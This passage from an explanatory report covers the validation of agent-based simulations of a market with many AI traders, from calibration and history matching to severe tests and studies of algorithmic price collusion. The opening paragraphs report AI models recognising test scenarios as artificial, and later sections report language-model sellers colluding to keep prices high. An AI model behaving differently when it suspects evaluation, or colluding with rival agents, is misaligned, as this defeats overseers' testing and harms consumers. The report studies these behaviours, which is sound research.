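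Newer Anthropic models behaved better in the scenarios, but they also recognised more often that the scenarios were artificial, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. A model's judgement about what is real is also unreliable. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. The institute therefore advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said its setting is artificial.

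More realistic simulations can help. An earlier study by the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), produced simulated runs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The market team could give its agents a mixture of real and simulated trading records and ask them which are which. If the agents are right about half the time, there is less reason to worry that they recognize the simulation.

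The team should include crashes in that mixture. A simulated day with small price moves may be indistinguishable from a real one, but a market in which the price has fallen by 30% and nobody is buying looks like a test. The agents might therefore behave naturally until the failure begins and artificially afterward. Agents built on the same model would also tend to start treating the market as a test at the same moment. If that makes them stop trading, the simulation will show buyers withdrawing simultaneously, which is the same result the team claims to have discovered.

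### From parts to the whole

Even when the program and the agents pass these checks, the team still has to argue that sound parts add up to a sound simulation of the market. Engineers who cannot test a complete system often test its components, then groups of components, and rely on a model for the whole. The best-known case is the US nuclear stockpile. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and its weapons laboratories then had to certify each year that ageing warheads would still work. They test components such as detonators and batteries, and they run experiments in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction. They then use computer simulations to predict from these results how a complete weapon would perform.

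The laboratories summarise the result as a ratio of margin to uncertainty. In a two-stage weapon, for example, the first stage has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin is the difference between the energy the designers expect and the minimum required. The uncertainty covers what they don't know about either figure. If the expected energy is 10 units, the minimum is 7 and the uncertainty is 1.5, the ratio is 3/1.5 = 2. A ratio well above 1 is reassuring only if the uncertainty includes everything it should.

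The laboratories can check their simulations against more than 1,000 earlier nuclear tests, which is a great advantage over anyone simulating a market of AI agents. They also know the order in which the parts of a warhead act on each other, and those parts don't change their behaviour in response to a forecast.

The same ratio shows how a market can fail even though every trader in it has passed its test. Suppose the invented team tests AI traders one at a time and finds that each keeps buying after a sharp fall nine times out of ten. With an AI share of 40%, the market has 400 AI traders, and say trading continues as long as 300 of them keep buying. On average 360 will, so the margin is 60. If the traders decide independently, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6. Taking two standard deviations, or 12, as the uncertainty gives a ratio of 60/12 = 5, which looks very safe.

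Now suppose all 400 run on the same model, and whatever makes one withdraw makes them all withdraw. Each still buys nine times out of ten, so the individual tests give the same results and the margin is still 60. But one sharp fall in ten now leaves the market with no AI buyers, so the standard deviation is 400 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 120, and the ratio drops to 60/240 = 0.25.

A test at the middle level would show the difference. If the team shows ten agents the same fall at once, independent agents will all withdraw about once in ten billion trials, and identical agents once in ten. Thirty trials would probably be enough to distinguish the two, since identical agents have only a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of never withdrawing in that many trials.

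Tests with small groups can still miss a failure that only large groups produce. After the Millennium Bridge closed, its engineers had people walk across it in growing numbers. With 156 walkers on one span the deck barely moved, but with ten more it began to sway strongly. AI traders that respond to one another's sales could have a similar threshold, and a trial with ten agents, or even 100, might be far too small to reach it.

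In guidance written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues propose testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, from simulation through to deployment. They want several methods to produce converging evidence, including simulations, observational data, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to break the system. They judge each method by its validity, which for them includes whether a test measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results, agrees with real outcomes and makes sense in theory and in practice. For example, a test that claims to measure when AI traders sell could give consistent results and still be invalid because it measures how they write about risk.

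For AI traders, the stages might begin with agents that follow live prices without placing orders. Firms could then give them small sums to trade with, and the regulator could let their share of the market rise a few percentage points at a time. This would test how the agents interact, which tests of single agents cannot do. But Reid and colleagues wrote for a single organisation that controls all its agents, and nobody controls all the agents in a market. A quiet year at a 20% share would also be weak evidence about a 40% share, especially if no large sale happened that year. And going back a stage would be harder than clearing a bridge, because by then some firms might have laid off the human traders who would have to step in.

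## Calibrating to stylised facts

The research team in the invented case can also point to its calibration to ten years of real share prices. The team matched stylised facts, which are broad regularities that appear in many data sets across shares, countries and decades. The simulated prices don't match the real ones day by day, as expected, because chance events affect both.

### Cont's eleven facts

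The standard list of stylised facts about financial markets has eleven entries. Cont (2001) compiled it in *Empirical properties of asset returns* from decades of research on returns, the proportional changes in price over a fixed period such as a minute or a day. In *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023) looked for all eleven in the stocks of the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index, using every trade from October 2018 to March 2019.

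| Stylised fact | Meaning | Found in the Dow shares? |
|---|---|---|
| No autocorrelation | A rise gives almost no clue to the direction of the next change, except over very short periods | Yes |
| Heavy tails | Extreme changes are much more common than a bell curve implies | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices have large falls but no equally large rises | No |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Changes over longer periods look more like a bell curve | Yes |
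| Intermittency | Large changes come in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Large changes tend to follow large changes, in either direction | Yes |
| Conditional heavy tails | Extremes remain too common even after a correction for clustering | Yes |
| Slow decay | The link between the sizes of earlier and later changes fades slowly | Yes |
| Leverage effect | Volatility tends to rise when prices fall | No |
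| Volume/volatility correlation | Heavy trading accompanies large price changes | Yes |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long periods predicts short-period volatility better than the reverse | No |

Researchers often measure heavy tails by kurtosis, K = ⟨(r − r̄)⁴⟩/σ⁴ − 3, where r is a return, r̄ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation of returns, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the data. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. One-minute returns on the Dow shares had kurtoses from about 10 to more than 1,000. Because the formula raises deviations to the fourth power, a handful of extreme minutes can account for most of the kurtosis.

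Matching the list of stylised facts is difficult. According to *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025), the model behind the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options reproduces only two of the eleven facts, while one agent-based model reproduces ten. Simulated traders who place random orders within a budget can make a market efficient, but according to Ishbulatov's *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), they do not produce heavy tails or volatility clustering.

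A modeller should check which facts hold in the market being simulated before adjusting the model to match them. One agent-based model reproduces ten facts, but Ratliff-Crain and colleagues did not find two of them in the Dow shares. Those two may still hold over longer periods, since the study covered only changes within a trading day.

Eight facts still held in 2018, although the typical gap between trades in a Dow share had fallen from about 23 seconds in the mid-1990s to less than a thousandth of a second. This gives some reason to expect the same facts to hold in a market full of AI agents. It also suggests that the facts depend little on who is trading, so a simulation can match them without representing AI traders correctly.

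### Fitting a model

To calibrate a simulation, the modeller chooses summary statistics, runs the simulation with trial parameters, and measures the distance between the simulated and real statistics. The modeller then adjusts the parameters and runs it again, repeating this until further adjustments no longer reduce the distance.

A popular way to measure that distance is the method of simulated moments. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, write it as follows:

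G(θ) = (1/I) Σᵢ [mᵢ(θ) − m]

f(θ) = G(θ)ᵀ W G(θ)

Here θ is a set of parameter values and I is the number of runs with those values. Run i gives a list of k summary statistics, mᵢ(θ), and m is the list of the same statistics for the real data. G(θ) is the list of average gaps between the two. W is a k × k table of weights, and the raised T turns the column of gaps into a row so that the product is a single number, f(θ). The modeller looks for the θ that minimises f(θ).

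W is usually the inverse of the covariance matrix of the real statistics, so a statistic that is hard to estimate gets less weight. If the errors in the statistics are uncorrelated, f(θ) is the sum of the squared gaps, each measured in standard errors. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes inverse-covariance weighting as the most principled choice, though many modellers weight all the statistics equally.

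Suppose the real market in the invented case has a daily volatility of 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, and a kurtosis of 8, with a standard error of 4. A simulation with a volatility of 1.1% and a kurtosis of 12 scores (0.1/0.05)² + (4/4)² = 4 + 1 = 5. The 10% error in volatility adds four times as much to the score as the 50% error in kurtosis. This weighting is statistically reasonable, because ten years of prices contain few extreme days from which to estimate kurtosis. But it gives the least weight to extreme days, which are what the regulator is worried about.

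Platt and Gebbie had this problem when they calibrated a simulated share market. Their best fits matched the average and standard deviation of the price series fairly well, but had a kurtosis of roughly 1.9 to 2.7, compared with 1.24 in the real series. They thought this was probably because kurtosis had a small weight in the calibration. (They measured the kurtosis of prices, not returns, so these numbers are not comparable with those for the Dow shares.)

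Finding the smallest distance is also hard. The same parameters give different results from one run to the next, and a search can get stuck on a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, trained a quick statistical approximation to rank candidate parameters, then ran the full simulation only on the better half. With their most accurate combinations of methods, this cut computing time by 32% on one economic model and 61% on another. The choice of distance measure affected the quality of the fit most. Two competent teams could therefore calibrate the same model to the same prices and end up with different parameters.

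### History matching

A search for the single best set of parameters can miss many others that fit nearly as well. In history matching, the modeller instead discards parameter values that are very unlikely to reproduce the data and keeps the rest. Vernon, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE*, applied this method to an agent-based model of COVID-19 that was too slow to run for every combination of parameters. They ran the model at a spread of parameter values and fitted an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the model's output with a margin of error.

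For each candidate set of parameters x, the modeller then calculates an implausibility:

I(x) = |E(x) − z| / √(V_em(x) + V_dis + V_obs)

E(x) is the emulator's prediction and z is the real observation. V_em(x) is the variance of the emulator's error, V_obs that of the measurement error, and V_dis that of the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best possible parameters. (I(x) is unrelated to I, the number of runs above.) *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) adds a fourth variance for differences between runs with the same parameters.

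The usual cut-off is 3, based on a theorem by the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim. It implies that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. The modeller discards every x with an implausibility above 3, runs the simulation at new points in the remaining region, refits the emulator and repeats. When there are several observations, modellers commonly use the largest implausibility.

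Andrianakis and colleagues used history matching on a simulation of HIV in Uganda with 22 parameters and 18 outputs to match. After nine rounds, a run with parameter values from the remaining region had a 65% chance of matching all 18. Most calibration methods return a best answer even when it is poor, but history matching can end with no parameter values left, which means the model is wrong, the program has a bug or somebody has underestimated the errors.

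The hypothetical team could simulate its large sale with every parameter set that survives calibration. If some of the simulated markets seize up at an AI share of 25%, others at 80% and others never, then ten years of prices do not determine the threshold, and the 40% figure depends on which set the team happened to choose.

### Allowing for the model's own errors

The result can depend heavily on the variance allowed for model discrepancy. Suppose real volatility is 1.0%, the emulator predicts 1.6%, and the standard deviations are 0.10 for emulator error and 0.05 for measurement error. If the team sets the discrepancy's standard deviation at 0.15, the implausibility is 0.6/√(0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0025) = 3.2, and the team discards the parameters. If the team sets it at 0.30, the implausibility is 1.9, and the team keeps them.

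Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan made discrepancy part of calibration in 2001. A simplified version of their equation is z = f(x*) + δ + e, where z is an observation, f(x*) is the model's output with its best parameters x*, δ is the discrepancy and e is the measurement error. Leaving out δ forces the parameters to make up for the model's errors. For example, if real traders sell early because their lenders demand repayment, but the model has no lenders, calibration may give the simulated traders unrealistically low selling limits. Simulated prices would then look right on ordinary days, but the limits would be wrong, and predictions for a market where lending works differently might be wrong too. Andrianakis and colleagues warn that ignoring discrepancy can produce overconfident estimates centred on the wrong values.

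The size of the discrepancy is hard to know. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* starts with a deliberately cautious allowance of ±15% of the model's output, then refines it. Modellers can learn about the discrepancy in ordinary conditions by comparing the model with new data, but they can't do this for conditions that nobody has observed.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan demonstrated the difficulty in 2014 with an imaginary machine. Their model assumed that the machine's output was proportional to the effort put in, but friction made the true output fall further below the model's as effort rose. When they ignored this discrepancy, they got a confident but wrong estimate of the machine's efficiency. Adding a flexible term for the discrepancy gave good predictions within the range of their data, but predictions beyond it were unreliable unless they also supplied realistic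 information about how the discrepancy behaved.

A crisis is outside the observed range in the same way. Suppose a certain sale on ordinary days lowers the simulated price by 10p and the real price by 11p, so the team adds 10% to each simulated fall. In a crisis, the simulation might give a fall of 30p, which the team would correct to 33p, while the real price falls by 60p because most buyers have left. No amount of data from ordinary days would have revealed this larger error.

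### Different mechanisms, same facts

A model with small errors may still have the wrong mechanism. Volatility clustering illustrates the equifinality described earlier, because quite different mechanisms can produce it. *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) reviews several explanations, including traders who switch between following trends and betting on a share's underlying value, traders with different time horizons, and investors who do nothing for long periods. Cont adds that in complicated models it is often unclear which part produces the stylised facts, or whether every part is needed.

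Platt and Gebbie found that a model could match the stylised facts and still leave its most important parameter undetermined. Other researchers had built the model to study flash crashes, and it simulates trading between high-frequency traders and slower ones. It reproduced heavy tails, volatility clustering and the absence of autocorrelation. Platt and Gebbie calibrated it to a week of Johannesburg share prices for the mining company Anglo American, hoping to learn how far high-frequency trading had spread in South Africa.

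The researchers adjusted ten parameters and repeated the search from many starting points. Only one parameter, which sets an upward drift in prices, settled on a consistent value, and seven had a haphazard effect on the fit. In the best-fitting set from one group of searches, 34% of traders were high-frequency (5,150, against 9,783 slower ones). When the researchers adjusted only four parameters and fixed the rest, the share in the best-fitting set was 88% (7,299 against 1,005). They concluded that their question was essentially impossible to answer with this model, and they doubted what its creators had inferred about high-frequency traders and flash crashes.

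The data covered one share for one week, so other data might give more precise parameter estimates. But *Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine* (2021) reports similar trouble with the parameters of another market model. The result should worry the regulator, because the proportion of high-frequency traders in that model plays much the same role as the proportion of AI agents in the invented one.

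Some arithmetic shows how little a good fit may be worth. Suppose there are two explanations for the seizure in the invented market. In the shared-model explanation, AI agents built on similar language models all stop buying at once. In the credit explanation, lenders cut off every trader, human or AI, after a large fall, and a cap on AI trading would do nothing. A calibrated simulation would match the stylised facts with probability 0.90 if it used the shared-model mechanism and 0.85 if it used the credit mechanism. If the regulator starts with even odds, a good fit raises the probability of the shared-model explanation to

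(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.514,

or about 51%. A failure to fit would have been more informative, lowering it to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 40%.

Both probabilities are high partly because the team can adjust either version until it fits. AI agents also did almost no trading in the ten years of data, so the shared-model mechanism had hardly any chance to affect those prices. This means the model would probably have fit the data even if its claim were false, so the fit is not a severe test of that claim.

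### A simulated Bitcoin crash

Flash crashes have happened many times in Bitcoin, so modellers can compare a simulated crash with real ones. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) did this for perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of Bitcoin and never expire. They found 66 crash-like events between June 2020 and December 2024, then simulated a market of 100 traders of four types: trend followers, traders who buy after deep falls, market makers who offer both to buy and to sell, and traders who act at random.

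The researchers in this study used the language model to set the traders' parameters, not to trade. They gave it statistics from the real crashes and asked it how each type of trader would behave, for instance how large its orders would be. They filtered out invalid answers, turned the rest into ranges of parameter values and fixed these ranges before the simulation began. They compared these parameters with two alternatives, broad random values and values from earlier studies, and based all their results on a fixed batch of 500 runs. A run counted as a crash if the price fell by at least 1.93% within a second.

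| Measure | Real data | Language model's values | Random values | Earlier studies' values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a crash | 5–40% (target range) | 17.6% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Average short-term fall | No figure | 1.33% | 0.61% | 1.13% |
| Persistence of volatility | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Net buying before the crash | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Net buying during the fall | −2.70 | −5.04 | −2.91 | −2.88 |
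| Tail thickness | 8,582 | 29 | 26 | 77 |

With the language model's values, 88 of the 500 runs crashed, which is well inside the target range, but the range is so wide that the values from earlier studies also produce a crash count inside it. The match on volatility persistence is even weaker evidence, because all three versions achieved it, including the one with random values. Net buying had the right sign in both phases, but selling during the fall was 87% too strong, a larger error than in either of the other versions.

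The largest mismatch was in tail thickness, which was about 295 times greater in real returns than in simulated ones. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the real figure comes only from periods around crashes, while the simulated figure also includes runs without crashes. Pham and colleagues still think much of the gap comes from the simulation's design. Prices respond in proportion to net orders, traders cannot change strategy during a run, and the filter removed the language model's most extreme suggestions. The types of trader also act independently, so it is unlikely that many traders will withdraw at the same time.

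The Bitcoin simulation produced a plausible number of crashes even though it largely left out simultaneous withdrawal, the mechanism the invented team says would freeze its market. A plausible crash rate is therefore weak evidence for that mechanism.

Pham and colleagues also estimated that reducing leverage would lower the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%, while reducing the imbalance between buying and selling would barely change it. Their measure of leverage combines the speed and acceleration of the price and contains no data on borrowing, so the estimate does not show that limiting borrowing would reduce crashes. The measure may mostly reflect that a crash is already starting. They restrict their causal claims to the simulator.

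### Matching many patterns

One remedy is to make the model match more kinds of evidence. The ecologist Volker Grimm and his co-authors set out this approach, called pattern-oriented modelling, in 2005. *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (McCulloch, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes it as trying to reproduce several patterns at once, at different levels of the system and different scales of space or time, and removing or changing any part of the model that the patterns do not require. The modeller checks the model while building it instead of only at the end. Many mechanisms may reproduce any one pattern, but far fewer should reproduce them all.

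In 2002 the ecologists Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used this method to test three theories of how trout choose where in a stream to feed. The theories were that fish try to grow as fast as possible, avoid dying in the short term, or maximise their chance of surviving and growing to maturity. Railsback and Harvey simulated fish following each theory and compared the results with six patterns in the behaviour of real trout, including their responses to high water, predators and a shortage of food. Only the theory about reaching maturity reproduced all six patterns, though a theory that nobody had tried might also have done so.

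The choice of patterns matters more than their number. Ten independent facts, each with the probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 from the earlier example, would raise even odds to only 64%, and Cont's facts overlap, so the real gain would be smaller. A single pattern could raise the odds more if the explanations disagree about it. Suppose the team tests whether deployed AI agents stop buying at the same time when credit is plentiful, and the probability of this is 0.80 under the shared-model explanation and 0.20 under the credit explanation. If the agents do stop at the same time, the probability of the shared-model explanation rises from 50% to 80%.

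The hypothetical team could measure patterns at several levels: how large a price fall makes one agent stop buying, how often ten agents stop together, how quickly buyers return after a large sale, and how prices behave over months. It will probably need many such patterns, because a trader built on a language model is far more complex than one with a fixed selling limit. As the title of *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2018) indicates, even a slightly more complex model can require much more calibration data.

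Even a good collection of patterns would come from small trials and markets with few AI agents. It might make the shared-model explanation much more likely than the credit explanation but still leave the threshold anywhere between 20% and 80%. The team also can't use the same patterns to build the simulation and to test it independently, so it should set some aside before adjusting the simulation.

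## Testing out of sample without the failure itself

An out-of-sample test compares a model's prediction with real data that wasn't used to build or tune the model. For the invented market, the ideal data would come from real exchanges where AI agents do 20%, 40% and 60% of the trading and somebody makes a large sale on each. Nobody has such data, but the team can test parts of its claim against other events.

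| Substitute | In the invented case | What it can test | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | Prices from the year after the calibration data end | Whether the fit to ordinary trading survives new data | What happens at a high AI share |
| Unusual regime | March 2020, when the pandemic hit share prices | How human buyers and the exchange's rules cope with stress | The AI agents, which barely traded then |
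| Near-miss | A day when many AI agents stopped buying but the market recovered | The early steps of the mechanism | Whether the later steps would follow |
| Similar system elsewhere | A foreign exchange with a higher AI share | The agents' interaction at full size | The effect of different rules, lenders and traders |
| Small experiment | Fifty deployed agents trading with volunteers on a laboratory exchange | Cause and effect, by changing one thing at a time | Behaviour in large numbers and with large sums |
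| Limited deployment | A temporary cap of 5%, then 10% | The agents' interaction in the market itself | Anything that starts only at a higher share |

Testing against the later period is the easiest of these tests to run, but it provides almost no evidence about the team's claim, because a year of prices with 2% AI trading would look much the same whether or not the seizure mechanism exists. Near-misses are more informative but harder to interpret. If half the AI agents stop buying one afternoon and the price recovers, the market may have come close to a seizure, or it may have a stabilizing mechanism that the simulation lacks, such as bargain hunters who start buying after twenty minutes. The team can tell these explanations apart only if it has predicted beforehand how many buyers should return, and when.

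Sometimes a field can test its models only against similar systems. Climate scientists, for example, used smoke from oil fires and wildfires to check models of nuclear winter.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very likely have produced a result that fit the claim less well if the claim were false. She calls such a test severe. A smoke alarm that sounds all day is not evidence of a fire, because it would sound without one.

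The team's calibration was not severe in this sense. It raised the probability of the shared-model mechanism (similar AI agents all stop buying at once) relative to the credit mechanism (lenders cut off every trader) from 50% to only 51%.

Now suppose a foreign exchange has a sharp fall on a day when credit is plentiful. The team predicts that AI agents built on the most popular language model will stop buying within the same minute, while agents built on other models carry on. If the shared-model mechanism is right, the probability of seeing this is 0.6, since the fall might be too small to set the agents off. If the credit mechanism is right, the probability is 0.1, since traders who use the same model might happen to borrow from the same nervous bank. If the exchange's records show the predicted pattern, the probability of the shared-model mechanism becomes

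(0.514 × 0.6) / (0.514 × 0.6 + 0.486 × 0.1) = 0.864,

or about 86%. If they don't show it, the probability falls to 32%. The team would have taken a real risk by making the prediction.

Mayo distrusts assigning probabilities to theories and would look mainly at the 0.1, the chance that the prediction comes true even if the claim is false. The regulator should examine it closely too, because if most users of the popular model turn out to share a lender, it might be 0.4, and the same observation would raise the claim's probability only to 61%. The calculation also assumes that one of the two mechanisms must be right.

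A test can be severe for one claim and useless for another. The pattern on the foreign exchange would be about equally likely whether the threshold for a seizure were 25% or 70%, so it would support the team's mechanism but not its proposed cap of 40%.

### Pricing software, from simulation to petrol stations

Economists who study pricing software ran simulations first and got field data later. They feared that programs setting prices for rival firms might learn to keep prices high without communicating or being told to. Nobody could discover this by testing one program alone, because the high prices depend on how the programs respond to each other.

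Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers, each run by a Q-learning algorithm, a simple program that learns by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a score for every combination of last period's two prices and the price it might charge next. With 15 possible prices per seller, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each period the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

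new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is last period's pair of prices, a is the price the algorithm chose, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the resulting pair of prices. The maximum runs over every price a′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how much weight a new result gets relative to old ones, and δ is the weight on future profit. At first the algorithm picks prices at random, but it does so less often over time.

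The researchers measured the profit gain, Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π̄ is the average profit once the algorithms have settled, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ is the profit a monopolist would make. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation and ran each one 1,000 times. The average gain ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

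Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high prices came from collusion or only from the algorithms' failure to learn by removing the conditions that make collusion profitable. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a rival for undercutting, made only modest profit gains. When the researchers reduced the weight on future profit to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, not far above the 12% that could result from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price. When they forced one seller to cut its price, its rival responded with a cut of its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. These results were good evidence about the mechanism inside the simulation, but not yet about real shops.

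Field evidence came from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in an article of the same title. The team tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as the researchers had expected.

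Stations that choose new software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology.

Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Stations in those markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The sizes of these effects are less certain than the pattern, since an earlier draft by Assad and co-authors estimated an average margin increase of 9%, and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

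These data were a fairly severe test of the claim that pricing software weakens competition. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, stations without rivals should have gained as well, and they did not. The data are weaker evidence that rival programs had learned to collude as the simulated ones did. Stations in the same town may have bought their software from the same supplier, whose program could hold prices up by passing information between them. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Both explanations predict that margins rise only where every station adopts the software, so that finding doesn't distinguish between them. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of who uses which software, which would be more useful here than several more years of petrol prices.

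The programs may not have been Q-learners. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which Q-learners did not collude if they continued to experiment enough.

### The argument about time

Speed is the most awkward mismatch between the simulation and the petrol stations. At a typical setting, the simulated algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle. German stations changed prices about once an hour, so if each period is one price change, settling would take about 97 years. Margins in the real market rose over about two years.

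Calvano and colleagues raised the problem themselves, pointing out that profits start to climb long before the algorithms settle and that firms could train their programs in advance. But when the researchers paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what an algorithm had learned applied only to its old rival. The profit gain then recovered to slightly below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

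Critics draw a harsher conclusion. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning learns to collude only over timescales too long to matter to a firm, and only when competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that algorithms without memory should reach competitive prices if they explore enough, though this can take an extremely long time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls the usual practice of giving every seller the same settings highly unrealistic, though its own results suggest that unequal technology can make collusion worse.

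*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) narrows the gap by replacing the table with neural networks, which update their estimates for neighbouring prices as well as for the price just charged. The simulated sellers needed about 50,000 periods to converge, or six years if prices are set hourly. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. Six years is still three times the estimate from the German data, and the neural networks are also less reliable than the table.

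A field study of another market could easily miss algorithms that keep prices high. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), algorithms can do this without punishing anyone, so a test that looks for punishment would not detect them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large the threat from self-learning algorithms is outside the markets studied so far.

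### Language models as sellers

The objection about learning time is much weaker for language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLM agents into essentially the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. They told each agent in plain language to maximise long-term profit, said nothing about cooperating, and did not reveal that the competitor was a computer. Prices rose well above the competitive level within runs of 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices are set hourly. The researchers later got the same result with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

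The wording of the instructions affected the results. One version repeated that long-term profit was the goal, while another mentioned that a lower price might sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) similarly found that results differed between English and Portuguese instructions. If a market team tests its agents with only one prompt, the results will also reflect that prompt's wording.

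Fish and colleagues also tested directly whether an agent's written reasoning affects its prices. They returned a run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue. It set substantially higher prices than it did without the replacement. The invented team could use the same method on an AI trader that is about to stop buying because it expects other AI agents to sell. The team would replace that expectation in the trader's written reasoning with a neutral thought and see whether the trader still stops buying.

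*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to a live test of an earlier model. It starts with a mathematical model of two sellers, which predicts that collusion weakens if one seller cares less about future profit than the other or sees less of the market's price data. It then tests these predictions with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. A check before those tests found that the agents came within 5% of the best price both for a monopolist and for a one-off competition.

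| Sellers in the experiment | Final price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Both predictions came true, but they specified only the direction of change. Random guessing would have got both directions right one time in four, so the test was only moderately severe. A prediction that the price premium would fall to between 8% and 12% would have been far riskier.

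The rows that the two-seller model did not predict are at least as useful. Pairing a large model with a small one hardly reduced prices, because the large model led and the small one followed. For a similar reason, a regulator who required a mix of large and small models to prevent simultaneous selling might be disappointed. A language model paired with a Q-learner did not sustain high prices. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their results held when firms used different pricing agents, so much may depend on how different the agents are.

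Human volunteers can supply the missing comparison. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, ran markets with people in the same environment as the simulated algorithms and varied how many firms used an algorithm. In markets with two firms, prices stayed level or rose as more firms used an algorithm. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. The invented team could similarly vary the share of AI participants on a small exchange, with real people replacing the language models that simulate them.

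All these experiments put real agents in an artificial market. Keppo and colleagues explain that large-scale public data doesn't exist yet because firms have only recently begun using language models to set prices. The largest market in their experiments had five sellers, compared with 1,000 traders in the invented market.

### Forecasting the UK lockdown

Economists had a chance to forecast a shock with no close precedent when the UK government imposed a COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020. In May, before official figures for the second quarter existed, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) forecast that the economy would be 21.5% smaller in that quarter than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. The median forecast by institutions and financial firms had been 16.6%, and the Bank of England's had been 30%.

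Their model divides the economy into 55 industries and moves forward one day at a time. Each industry hires or lays off workers, orders materials, produces as much as its workers and stocks allow, and shares out its output. The results depend heavily on what the model assumes happens when an input runs out. A standard fixed-recipe model treats every input as essential, so closing restaurants would stop steel production because steel firms buy restaurant meals. At the other extreme, a model that lets firms swap inputs freely could have them making steel with less iron and more energy.

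The researchers took an intermediate approach by asking industry analysts whether each industry could keep going for two months without each of its inputs. Steel makers, for example, need iron and energy but can manage without restaurants. The other parts of the model also came from separate sources, including tables of trade between industries, estimates of which jobs people could do at home, and a 2006 study by the US Congressional Budget Office of how consumers might behave in a pandemic. The researchers had no earlier lockdown to fit the model to. However, they compared a few versions of the model with early data and chose how to treat moderately important inputs partly by what fitted better, so the test was not completely out of sample.

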